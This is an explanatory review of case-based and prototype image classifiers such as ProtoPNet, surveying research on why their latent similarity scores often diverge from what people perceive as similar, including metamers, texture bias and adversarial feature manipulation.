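# Latent similarity and human perceptual similarity in case-based image models

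## How an image model classifies by comparing with stored examples

Case-based image models label a picture by comparing it with stored pictures, or parts of pictures, whose labels are known. Given a photograph of a bird, the model retrieves the closest stored examples and bases its answer on their species. The comparison also serves as the explanation, because the user can see the new photograph beside the stored ones and judge whether the likeness makes the answer credible. Ornithologists and radiologists often justify difficult identifications by making similar comparisons. An ordinary image classifier uses a neural network with millions of adjustable weights and gives only a label and a confidence.

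To compare pictures, the model uses a neural network, called the backbone, to turn each one into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors make up the latent space, and latent similarity is a score computed from the distance or angle between two of them. Perceptual similarity is how alike two pictures look to people, as shown by their ratings or choices. An explanation of the form "this looks like that" works only to the extent that the two kinds of similarity match, and researchers have found pairs of pictures with high latent similarity that look different to people, as well as the reverse.

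Much of the evidence concerns prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with stored parts. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on these networks from 2019 to 2025, 42 of them about images. One open problem it lists is that a similarity score does not show which property of two image parts (shape, color, texture) produced it.

### A vote among whole photographs

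The simplest case-based image model classifies an image by a vote among stored examples. For instance, it could compare a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker with the training photographs in CUB-200-2011, a standard dataset for this research. The dataset contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing, so a model has about 30 training photographs of each species to compare with. Many of the species differ only in details such as a wing bar or the color of a crown.

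Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built a simple version of the vote. Their backbone is ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network whose last stage outputs a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. The vector at each position is called a latent patch and represents one region of the photograph. Averaging the 49 latent patches gives a single vector for the whole photograph. The program computes this vector for every training photograph and ranks the photographs by their cosine distance from the woodpecker's vector. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors. The training photograph with the smallest distance is the nearest neighbor.

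The model then labels the image with the most common species among the 20 nearest photographs. Using 20 photographs worked better than using 10, 50 or 100. If 14 of the 20 show red-bellied woodpeckers, the label is red-bellied woodpecker and the confidence is 70%. As an explanation, the user sees up to five of these photographs, all showing the chosen species. They helped determine the label, unlike similar-looking examples that a program looks up afterwards to accompany an ordinary classifier's output.

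The vote was nearly as accurate as an ordinary classifier on the same backbone, naming the correct species for 85.46% of the test photographs against the classifier's 85.83%. That backbone was trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals. When Nguyen and colleagues substituted a backbone trained on ImageNet, a general collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, the vote's accuracy fell to 54.72%. The stored photographs and the voting rule were the same, but the new backbone mapped photographs to different vectors, so different photographs were nearest to each other. Nearness therefore depends on the backbone, unlike the similarity a person sees between two photographs.

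Votes need not count equally. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, compared several weightings on ImageNet using DINOv2, a backbone trained without labels. The single nearest neighbor gave the right label for 81.1% of images. Equal votes raised this to 83.2%, and weights that shrink exponentially with distance gave 83.3%. A softmax weighting, which favors the closest neighbors more sharply, and a weight of 1/(2 + rank) both gave 83.6%. Under all but the rank weighting, accuracy eventually declined as more neighbors were counted, which the researchers attributed to distant neighbors having too much influence. A linear classifier trained on the same vectors reached 86.3%. The gap is small enough to make voting a serious method, and voting has the practical advantage that new classes can be added without training. Geirhos and colleagues stored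 examples of 64 new classes and got about 87% accuracy on them, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed. With weighted votes, however, five pictures shown side by side may have contributed very unequally to the label.

### ProtoPNet and the comparison of parts

When a model classifies a bird by a vote over whole photographs, the user has to guess which part of the bird produced the match. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of images instead. Most later prototype networks build on ProtoPNet.

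The photograph of the woodpecker, cropped to the bird and resized to 224 by 224 pixels, again passes through a backbone, which produces a 7-by-7 grid of latent patches. Two small extra layers shorten each patch to 128, 256 or 512 numbers, each between 0 and 1. ProtoPNet does not average the 49 patches. It stores ten vectors of the same length for each of the 200 species, 2,000 in all. Each stored vector, called a prototype, stands for a typical image part, such as the head of a particular species, and the user sees it as a patch of a training photograph.

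The network computes the squared distance from every prototype to each of the 49 latent patches, a total of 98,000 distances per photograph, and converts each distance into a similarity score. It then keeps only the largest of the 49 scores for each prototype. The location of that score determines which region of the photograph the user sees marked. For the woodpecker, a head prototype of the correct species scored highest on the bird's head, at 6.499, and a wing prototype of the same species scored highest on the wing, at 4.392.

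The last layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up into one total for each of the 200 species. At the start of training, the weight is 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other species. The softmax function converts the totals into probabilities, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. Each total depends mainly on the scores for that species' own prototypes, such as those for the head or wing.

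Training has three stages, and Chen and colleagues can repeat the cycle.

1. **Shaping the latent space.** With the last layer fixed, the procedure adjusts the backbone and the prototypes to reduce the sum of three terms. One is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The cluster loss takes, for each training photograph, the smallest squared distance between any of its latent patches and any prototype of its own species, and averages these over all photographs. The separation loss does the same with the prototypes of all other species and puts a minus sign in front, so that reducing it pushes those distances up.
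2. **Projection.** The procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of the same species. From then on the prototype is literally the vector of a real image part, and that part can stand for it on the screen.
3. **Adjusting the last layer.** With everything else fixed, the procedure tunes the weights and adds a penalty that drives those between a species and other species' prototypes toward zero. The aim is to avoid reasoning of the kind "this is species A because it does not resemble species B".

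In their replication for *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the cluster loss by 0.8 and the separation loss by 0.08, so the pull toward a species' own prototypes counted ten times as much as the push away from other species' prototypes. The only outside information used in training is each photograph's species label. Nobody marks where the head is or which patches look alike. The cluster loss is easy to satisfy, since a photograph needs only one latent patch close to one prototype of its species.

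Projection could make the classifier less accurate because it moves the prototypes after training. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only a little and the winning species leads the runner-up by a large enough margin. The required margin is 2m log((1+δ)(2−δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ, a number between 0 and 1, limits the movement. With ten prototypes per species, this is about 14 points or more, which exceeds the woodpecker's head and wing scores combined (10.9). The guarantee therefore covers only predictions with a wide lead.

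To display a prototype, the program enlarges its 7-by-7 map of scores to the size of the training photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest-scoring 5% of pixels. The overlay is therefore based on only 49 scores, and Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* that any smooth gradient in it probably comes from the enlargement.

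On cropped CUB-200-2011 photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3.5 points of an ordinary classifier's on every backbone that Chen and colleagues tried. With ResNet-34 it reached 79.2%, against 82.3% for the ordinary classifier, and with the two older VGG backbones it did slightly better than the ordinary classifier. Adding together the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but gave users three times as many prototypes to inspect.

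### What a similarity score means

The conversion from distance to score is a single formula. With d for the squared distance between a latent patch and a prototype, and ε for a small positive constant that keeps the result finite at d = 0,

score = log((d + 1) / (d + ε)).

The logarithm is the natural one. Hoffmann and colleagues print the same formula with the plain distance in place of its square. Since they report using exactly the setup of Chen and colleagues, the difference may be one of notation only, but it matters to anyone who wants to work back from a score to a distance. With ε = 0.0001 the two versions give these values:

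| Squared distance d | Distance | Score, squared distance | Score, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 4.61 | 2.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 2.40 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The maximum score is 9.21, for identical vectors. In the table, the squared-distance score drops steeply while the vectors are close and then flattens, so a prototype adds almost nothing to a species' total once d exceeds 1. Hoffmann and colleagues call a score of 4 or more very high in practice. With squared distance, a score of 4 requires d of about 0.019, or a typical difference of about 0.012 per number if d is spread evenly over a vector of 128 numbers between 0 and 1. The woodpecker's head scored 6.499, which corresponds to d of roughly 0.0014.

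In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against a head prototype of the related Brewer's sparrow, also a small brown bird. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31, a factor of sixteen. A score of 3.954 means that two vectors nearly coincide, but it does not show what the two image parts have in common. The formula adds the differences over all the numbers in the vector, and none of these numbers has a fixed meaning such as "brown" or "curved".

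Many later models use the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the score. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction and does not depend on the vectors' lengths. Li and colleagues tabulate fourteen related models, of which four use the cosine; squared or plain distance is the most common choice. If both vectors have length 1, their squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.02.

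Researchers changed from distance scores to cosine scores to improve accuracy. On CUB-200-2011 with a DenseNet-121 backbone, Li and colleagues got 68.7% with cosine scores and only 33.6% with the original distance score. Chen and colleagues had reached 80.2% with the same backbone and the distance score, so training conditions probably explain much of the 33.6% result. *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, by Moffett, Willard and colleagues, makes a more careful comparison, with a separate search for good training settings for each score. According to its appendix, cosine scores gave 78.6% against 69.2% for distance scores with a DenseNet-161 backbone, and 86.5% against 84.5% with a ResNet-50. Scaling the vectors to length 1 before taking the distance closed most of the gap. These results don't measure whether the matches look right to people. Because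 the two scores use different scales, a "4" from ProtoPNet and a "0.99" from a cosine model may describe about the same closeness, so a user has to know which scale is in use.

### How researchers measure perceptual similarity

Latent similarity comes out of a formula. For perceptual similarity researchers have to ask people, and the way they ask affects what they get.

The most direct method is to ask participants to rate how alike two pictures are, say from 1 to 5, and check whether the average ratings rise and fall with the latent scores. Ratings give a graded answer for every pair, but people use scales differently, and noise in the ratings can hide a small difference between two good matches.

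Forced-choice tasks avoid the need for a rating scale. Participants see a reference picture and two candidates and pick the one that looks more like the reference, or they see three pictures and pick the odd one out. Researchers measure how often these choices agree with the model's and compare that rate with chance, which is one half for the first task and one third for the second. Participants must answer even when neither candidate resembles the reference, so a model can agree with them on most choices and still display matches that nobody would call similar.

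Selection is the method that most closely fits the task of judging explanations. Participants see a prototype together with the image parts that the model matched to it and mark the pairs they find acceptable. The share of accepted pairs is easy to interpret, though it depends on how strict the instructions are. All these methods also leave open in what respect two image parts should be alike. Two heads can share a color but differ in bill shape, so participants who attend to different features will give different answers unless the instructions specify which features to compare.

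Studies also differ in what they compare. *The challenge of representation learning* (2023) computes cosine similarities between two images, between two categories, and between an image and its own category, and compares each with human data. A model can do well on one of these comparisons and poorly on another. For example, if a model and people agree that "sparrow" is closer to "finch" than to "truck", that is only weak evidence that they would agree on how similar two patches of wing are.

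Some experiments measure whether explanations help people. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants saw a photograph with the model's label, confidence and explanation, and answered yes or no to whether the label was correct. The bird part of the study had 355 participants. Their accuracy measures how useful the display is for catching errors rather than how similar the pictures look, since they could have answered correctly without finding the displayed pictures especially alike.

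### The two-way condition

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that, for ProtoPNet to be interpretable, it must give two image patches a high latent similarity score if and only if the patches look similar to a human.

They define a system as interpretable if its descriptions match its actual computation and are simple enough for a person to understand, in a vocabulary that means something to that person. ProtoPNet describes a decision with pairs of patches, one from the input and one from a training photograph. People also explain judgments to each other by pointing at such pairs, but this only works when the listener finds the two things similar for the same reasons as the speaker. Otherwise, the listener needs some other way to learn the speaker's reasons. For ProtoPNet, the only other source is its latent vectors, which come from a convolutional network and which people cannot read. They conclude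 that the network and the person have to agree about what is similar.

The argument's weak point is that its premise concerns shared reasons, whereas its condition requires only shared verdicts on pairs of patches. The condition is necessary if the premise holds, because shared reasons would lead to shared verdicts, but it is not sufficient. A network could rate two red heads as similar because of the background texture, while a person agrees because both heads are red. The explanation would then be misleading even if the network and the person agreed on every pair.

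It is also unclear which human the condition refers to. The heads of a clay-colored sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow look much the same to most people, but a network that names bird species has to score them differently, and the separation loss trains it to do so. Read literally, the condition is violated here, but it may not be if the human is an expert birder. The human-to-network half of the condition is therefore most convincing when the two patches show the same part of the same species, or are two copies of one photograph, because the task then gives no reason for the scores to differ.

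A weaker requirement is that users be able to predict the model. They need not agree that two matched patches are similar, as long as they can learn which patches will match and what label will follow. Someone who discovers that a network matches on hue alone can foresee its behavior, including its mistakes, while disagreeing with half of its matches. This requirement is easier to meet and to test, because researchers can show people new pictures and ask them what the model will answer. However, the displayed patches are no longer enough to make the model understandable, because the user relies on a rule about hue that a single pair of patches does not reveal. As Elhadri and colleagues note, a match leaves open whether shape, color or texture was responsible. The matches must also be regular, since people cannot learn to predict them if they change with details people cannot see.

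Latent similarity can differ from human perceptual similarity in two ways, and either can occur without the other. A false match is a pair of images or patches that are close together in latent space but look different to people. A missed match is a pair that look alike to people but are far apart in latent space. Hoffmann and colleagues produced both in ProtoPNet by making hard-to-notice changes to photographs. Users can spot a false match because the display shows both images or patches. A missed match does not appear in the display, so users can notice it only indirectly, when the model returns different prototypes or a different label for a picture nearly identical to an earlier one.

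## Why distance in latent space departs from what people see

A model can produce false matches and missed matches without being faulty, because ordinary training never compares latent distances with human judgments of similarity. Training on labels places pictures that look different close together in latent space and makes distances depend on features that people overlook. The display is a separate problem, because the rectangle on the screen can differ from the area that determined the score.

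### Pictures with the same label move together

Two training photographs of a red-bellied woodpecker can look quite different to a person, for example if one shows the bird in full profile on a bare trunk and the other shows it half hidden behind leaves. The usual cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the correct species. Each training step therefore moves both photographs' latent vectors toward the direction that the last layer associates with this species and away from the directions of the other 199 species. Keeping the two vectors apart does not reduce this loss, so the distance between them tends to shrink during training.

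Neural collapse is the limit of this process. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, describe two changes late in training with cross-entropy, the standard penalty for wrong labels. The vectors in each class converge toward their class mean, and the class means settle into a simplex equiangular tight frame, in which all the means are equally far apart. With C classes, and after subtracting the overall mean, the cosine between any two class means is −1/(C − 1). For 200 bird species that is about −0.005, so the means are almost exactly at right angles to each other.

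At this limit, latent similarity would show only whether two photographs have the same label. The woodpecker in profile and the one behind the leaves would lie at the same point, which is a false match. The look-alike clay-colored and Brewer's sparrows would lie as far from each other as either does from a pelican, which is a missed match.

Jia and colleagues argue that neural collapse also makes prototypes redundant. If all latent patches of a species approach the same mean vector, the species' prototypes have no other vector to converge to, so they approach it too. ProtoPNet's cluster loss strengthens this convergence. The user would then see essentially the same comparison ten times.

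The argument describes a limit, and it assumes that individual latent patches collapse as well as whole-image representations. A working ProtoPNet stops well short of that. If its latent patches had fully collapsed, all 49 patches of the woodpecker would be the same vector, and no prototype could score higher on the head than on the wing. Neural collapse is better read as the direction in which label training pushes the latent space, and how far a given model has moved that way has to be measured.

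*The challenge of representation learning* measures the overall effect by comparing 26 image classifiers with human data. The 480 participants saw sets drawn from 3,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures and picked the most and the least similar pair in each set. The researchers converted these choices into a similarity score for each pair, then computed the rank correlation between these scores and the cosine similarities at every layer of every classifier. The highest correlation, 0.774, came from a layer of GoogLeNet, a 2015 network that labels 66.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The most accurate classifier in the set labels 79.6% correctly. Across five kinds of human data, networks of medium accuracy tended to do best, so a decade of gains in labeling accuracy had not improved the match with human similarity judgments.

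The researchers speculate that the cause is standard training, which treats every wrong label alike. Labeling a spotted salamander as a European fire salamander counts as an error just as much as labeling it as a toaster. This may lead classifiers to give fine details as much weight as overall form, or more, whereas people judge similarity mainly by overall form. The networks tested date from 2019 or earlier, so the finding is weak evidence about recent backbones. It does suggest that choosing the most accurate backbone is a poor way to get matches that look right.

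### Any cue that separates the classes will do

A model trained on labels also learns to use any feature that correlates with a label, whether or not people notice it. If most photographs of one duck species have rippled water behind the bird, ripples will help identify the species. A latent patch from a photograph of a different bird on rippled water may then lie close to a prototype of that duck, even though the user sees no likeness between the two birds.

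Texture is the best-known example. In 2019 a team led by Robert Geirhos reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on shape. In such a network's latent space, the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin can lie closer to elephants than to cats. To reduce this reliance, the team created Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with altered surface textures that leaves shape as the more reliable cue. Networks trained on it depend less on texture. Later research suggests that training on images together with text also changes how much networks rely on shape relative to texture.

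Latent distances can also leave out features that people use. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used 360 photographs of rocks. Earlier research had collected human similarity ratings for these photographs and used them to build an eight-dimensional map, where rocks that people rate as similar lie close together. Its dimensions include lightness, grain size and red-green hue. Sanders and colleagues built the same kind of map from the distances between vectors, rotated it to fit the human map as closely as possible, and correlated the two along each dimension.

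With vectors from ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.69 for lightness and 0.76 for grain size, but only 0.01 for red-green hue. CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with their captions, did better on lightness (0.86) and grain size (0.84) but almost as badly on hue (0.09). A reddish and a greenish rock of the same lightness and grain could therefore be close neighbors for either network. The vectors may still contain information about hue, since a map with only eight dimensions keeps what contributes most to the distances and drops the rest. But a case-based image model picks its examples by those distances. Rocks are also an unusual test. Color is more useful for telling bird species apart, so a backbone trained on that task might keep more of it.

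### Model metamers: images built to match

Examples such as the two rocks suggest that false matches exist, but they do not show how different two images can look when a network gives them nearly the same vectors. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* by constructing such images. In color science, metamers are lights that differ physically but look identical to people. A model metamer is an image that differs from a natural image but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network.

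To make a model metamer, the researchers recorded the network's activations for a natural photograph at a chosen stage. They then started a second image as random noise and gradually changed its pixels to bring its activations at that stage closer to the photograph's, keeping the network's weights fixed. They accepted the result only if the two sets of activations matched far better than those of randomly chosen pairs of pictures on three measures, and if the network gave both images the same label. Since each stage of the network uses only the output of earlier stages, a match at one stage carries over to all later ones.

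Participants then tried to recognize the metamers. They saw an image, followed by a noise pattern to cut off further viewing, and clicked on one of 16 icons for object categories. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The first experiment, with 22 participants, covered five standard networks trained on ImageNet. The second, with 21 participants, covered five networks trained on larger datasets.

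For all ten networks, participants recognized fewer metamers from each successive stage and were close to guessing at the last stages, while the networks labeled the metamers as reliably as the natural photographs. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and the participants' wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, which suggests that little of the original object was still visible.

Feather and colleagues did not test prototype networks, but these networks compute their scores from the output of the backbone's late layers. If a noise image and a photograph of a woodpecker have nearly the same grid of latent patches, they are nearly the same distance from every prototype. The model would therefore match a region of the noise image to the same woodpecker-head prototype as the photograph, with nearly the same score.

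Training on labels explains at most part of the mismatch. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels to give similar vectors to different crops of one picture. Some had more recognizable metamers at middle stages, but at the final stages recognition again approached chance. Reliance on texture is also at most part of the explanation, since two networks trained on Stylized ImageNet had metamers that were no easier to recognize than those of ordinary networks.

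In a further test, metamers made for a late stage of one standard network were mostly unrecognizable to other networks too, and those that other networks did recognize tended to be the ones that people recognized. The researchers conclude that much of the mismatch is specific to each network. Different backbones discard different information. If this carries over to ordinary photographs, two case-based image models with equal accuracy could have quite different false matches.

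Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with small pixel changes computed to cause a wrong label, reduced the mismatch. It made metamers easier to recognize in every variant that Feather and colleagues tried, whereas training with random pixel changes of the same size did not. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognize than natural images, and a test with only 16 possible answers overstates how recognizable badly distorted pictures are. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those more resistant to adversarial changes did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant).

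Metamers are extreme cases, made by a search that starts from noise, whereas a case-based image model stores ordinary photographs. The experiment therefore shows that two images can be very close in latent space and look nothing alike, but it does not measure how often real photographs form false matches.

### The displayed rectangle and the pixels behind the vector

Some matches look wrong because the user sees only some of the pixels that influenced them. ProtoPNet displays each latent patch as if it described only its own square of 32 by 32 pixels. But the backbone computes each patch through dozens of layers, most of which mix information from neighboring positions. Each of these mixing layers enlarges the area that a patch depends on, which can grow to cover the whole photograph. A patch over a woodpecker's head can therefore depend on the wing, the trunk or the sky.

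*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the regions displayed for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree contain the pixels that matter. ProtoTree is a prototype network that reaches its label through a decision tree with a prototype at each fork. The paper compared the default display, an enlarged grid of scores, with two methods that trace a score back through the layers to individual pixels. One of them, prototype relevance propagation, gives each pixel a share of the score.

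The researchers first tested each method by deletion. They masked the pixels it ranked as most important, up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained. The score should drop sharply if the method has found the right pixels. For ProtoTree's prototypes on bird photographs, masking the pixels chosen by the default display had almost no effect, leaving the score at 98% of its original value on average. Masking those chosen by relevance propagation reduced it to 77%.

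The second check used the outlines of the birds, which CUB-200-2011 supplies for every photograph. The researchers counted a region as off the bird if less than 5% of its most important pixels lay inside the outline. The share of off-bird regions depended heavily on the method:

| Model and backbone | Regions shown | Default display | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Prototypes | 35.4% | 0.5% |
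| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Test images | 51.9% | 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Prototypes | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Test images | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Prototypes | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Test images | 23.3% | 16.6% |

Nearly all of ProtoTree's matches involve the bird, but its display would lead a user to conclude that the model compares branches and sky in half of them. The gap is much smaller for ProtoPNet, partly because its photographs are cropped to the bird, so even a badly placed rectangle usually lands on feathers. With the older VGG-19 backbone, a sizable share of ProtoPNet's regions lay off the bird under both methods, so in that case the display showed a real fault of the model.

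These results complicate any study that asks people whether matched patches look alike, because participants judge the displayed rectangles. If the rectangles are in the wrong place, participants may say "no" to a match that would have looked reasonable if displayed correctly. They may also say "yes" because a rectangle is on the bird's head, even though the score came partly from the background.

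In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured how much the area outside the rectangle can affect a prototype's score. For each test photograph in CUB-200-2011, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew the rectangle around the highest-scoring 10% of pixels. They then searched for changes to pixels outside the rectangle that would lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the rectangle, no such change could lower it.

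The test covered four prototype networks with a ResNet-34 backbone, each trained three times, with the results averaged. Two were ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The others were ProtoPool, in which species share prototypes, and TesNet, which scores a latent patch by projecting it onto the prototype vector instead of measuring a distance.

| Model | Fall in the top score | Change in the rectangle's location | Additional other-species prototypes that score higher | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
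|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The change in location is the share of the combined area of the old and new rectangles that lies in only one of them. All four models lost accuracy, even though no pixel had changed in the region that supposedly explained the match. The falls in score are hard to compare across models because each model converts closeness into a score differently. ProtoPNet's logarithm also makes its fall look small relative to the change in distance. A drop of 23.7% from a score of 4 means the distance in the formula grows from about 0.019 to 0.050.

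This test deliberately searches for the most damaging pixel changes, so it shows how far the surroundings can influence a match. Ordinary backgrounds presumably influence it less. Two other results support the explanation based on area. ProtoPNet's top score fell by only 7.0% with VGG-16, whose positions draw on a narrower area than ResNet-34's. On ResNet-34, covering random rectangles in half of the training images with noise or gray reduced the fall from 23.7% to 5.0%, and accuracy after the attack was 77.0%, higher than the original model's accuracy before it. This training presumably teaches the network to recognize a bird part without relying on its surroundings.

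A display can also mislead when distance and appearance agree. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) trained a network at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid to separate handwritten zeros from other digits. It labeled 99.83% of test images correctly. One of its four prototypes clearly looked like a zero, yet the last layer linked it mainly to the class "others", with a weight of 66%. The researchers present this as a gap between visual similarity and the model's internal representation. But the twelve test images closest to this prototype in latent space were all zeros, so distance and appearance agreed, and the conflict arose in the weights that turn distances into a label. The researchers used only simple digits and collected no ratings from people, so the result is a warning about inferring a class from a prototype's appearance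 rather than evidence of false matches.

### Where latent distance follows perception

Despite these causes, latent distances capture much of what people see. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) collected 484,000 human judgments of small image patches. In the main task, participants saw a patch and two distorted versions of it, for example one blurred and one with shifted colors, and chose the version closer to the original. Distances from three networks trained to classify images agreed with these choices 67% to 69% of the time, against 63% to 64% for older formulas that compare pixels or local structure. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed roughly half of the gap between the older formulas and human consistency. Networks trained without labels did about as well, but networks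 with random weights did hardly better than the older formulas. In the rock study by Sanders and colleagues, vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, came closer still to human perception. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the similarity of every pair of rocks from 1 to 9, the resulting map correlated with the human one at 0.93 for lightness, 0.86 for grain size and 0.91 for shininess. It also predicted how people sort rocks into categories better than the human map did, perhaps because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. Both findings have limited bearing on case-based image models. Zhang and colleagues compared distorted copies of the same patch, whereas a prototype network compares parts of different birds. GPT-4o received the two pictures in each pair together, whereas distances between separately computed vectors almost entirely missed red-green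 hue in the same study.

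## Nearest neighbors of whole images

When a model labels a photograph by a vote among 20 retrieved training photographs, the user can recount the votes, but recounting doesn't explain why the model retrieved those 20 out of several thousand. The model chooses them by latent distance alone, so a mismatch between latent and perceptual similarity affects the result by changing which photographs are retrieved.

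### Neighbors at every layer

The simple vote compares photographs only at the last stage of the backbone. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched for nearest neighbors at every layer of an ordinary trained network. Their procedure has four steps.

1. The program runs every training picture through the network and stores the output of each layer.
2. For a new picture, it finds at each layer the 75 training pictures whose stored outputs have the highest cosine similarity to the new picture's output, and it collects their labels.
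3. For each possible label, it counts the neighbors, over all layers, that carry a different label. A high count means that the training data give the label little support.
4. It compares this count with the counts for several hundred held-out pictures and their true labels. The label's score is the share of held-out pictures whose count is at least as high.

The predicted label is the one with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility. Suppose a handwritten digit has 300 neighbors across a network's four layers, and 60 of them carry a label other than "4". If 150 of 750 held-out digits have at least 60 neighbors whose labels differ from their own, the label "4" scores 0.2. This score is low because the other 600 held-out digits have fewer such neighbors, but "4" is still the prediction if every other label scores lower.

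The procedure hardly changed accuracy. It labeled 99.1% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.2% for the network alone, 90.9% compared with 90.6% for photographed house numbers, and 93.6% compared with 93.4% for traffic signs. It was better at detecting pictures that the model should not label at all. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the digit model pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's probability for its chosen label averaged 33%.

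Comparing layers is most informative when someone has altered a picture slightly to cause a wrong label. At the early layers, many of the picture's neighbors still belong to its true class, and neighbors from the wrong class dominate only at later layers. The early neighbors of altered traffic signs also had a wider mix of labels than those of unaltered signs. Against an attack that looks for the smallest effective change, counting the neighbors at all layers recovered the true label for 94.4% of digits and 74.5% of traffic signs, compared with 0.7% and 3.0% for the network alone. Against an attack that takes many small steps up to a fixed limit, the same count recovered only 16.8% and 13.6%, although most of the wrong labels had low credibility.

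A user who doubts a match at the last layer can therefore look at the neighbors from earlier layers. If those have a different label, the later layers produced the match, which is a reason to distrust it. But the check only compares labels. If a network matches a woodpecker to other woodpeckers because of the bark behind them, the labels agree at every layer and the credibility is high.

The neighbors can also suggest why a model made a mistake. An ImageNet network labeled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training pictures from the basketball class and found seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. After they cropped the football out, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest pictures in that class showed white tennis players, dressed in white, on green lawns. They conjecture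 that the ball contributed to the first label, alongside the skin-color bias that other researchers had suggested. The crop gives this conjecture some support, but looking at the neighbors alone could not show whether the ball, skin color, clothing or pose led to the label, because the players shared several of these features with the photograph.

### Moving one image's vector next to another's

The choice of neighbors is also easy to manipulate. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started with two unrelated photographs, a source and a guide. They searched for a picture that looks like the source but has nearly the same vector as the guide. With φ(I) for the network's output at a chosen layer, they solved

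minimize ‖φ(I) − φ(I_guide)‖² over all pictures I, subject to max |I − I_source| < δ.

The maximum is taken over all pixels and color channels, so no value may change by more than δ. Sabour and colleagues usually set δ to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The objective is just the distance to the guide's vector and uses no labels. The search resembles the one for model metamers, except that it starts from a photograph and has to stay close to it, so the result still looks like that photograph. Sabour and colleagues inspected the altered photographs by eye and could not make out the guide in any of them.

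They ran the search on more than 20,000 pairs at the last hidden layer of Caffenet, an early ImageNet network. With δ = 10, the altered picture was on average about 12% as far from the guide as the original source was. In a separate set of 100 random pairs, the network gave the altered picture the guide's label in 95 cases and never gave it the source's.

Sabour and colleagues altered pictures so that a network's activations for each one closely matched its activations for a different picture, the guide. For each of six networks, they took 100 pairs and compared the three nearest neighbors of the altered picture with those of the guide. All three were the same in 71% to 91% of pairs, depending on the network, and at least two were the same in 95% to 100%. In one example, an altered photograph of a car produced almost the same activations as a photograph of a dog, so a nearest-neighbor search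 on that layer would retrieve dogs for a picture that people would call a car. The search would falsely match the altered car with dogs and miss the match with its original.

A user who sees a car next to five dogs will notice that something is wrong. But if the source were a clay-colored sparrow and the guide a Brewer's sparrow, the retrieved photographs would all show small brown birds, and only an expert could tell from the display that the model had compared the photograph with the wrong species.

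Sabour and colleagues also found that, on average, other networks mislabeled 54% of the pictures made for one network, but usually not with the guide's label, so the new neighbors are specific to that network. The search often failed on low-resolution pictures and hand-drawn characters unless the researchers allowed visible changes. It worked about as well on a network with random orthogonal weights as on the trained one, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from the structure of these networks, not only from what they learn.

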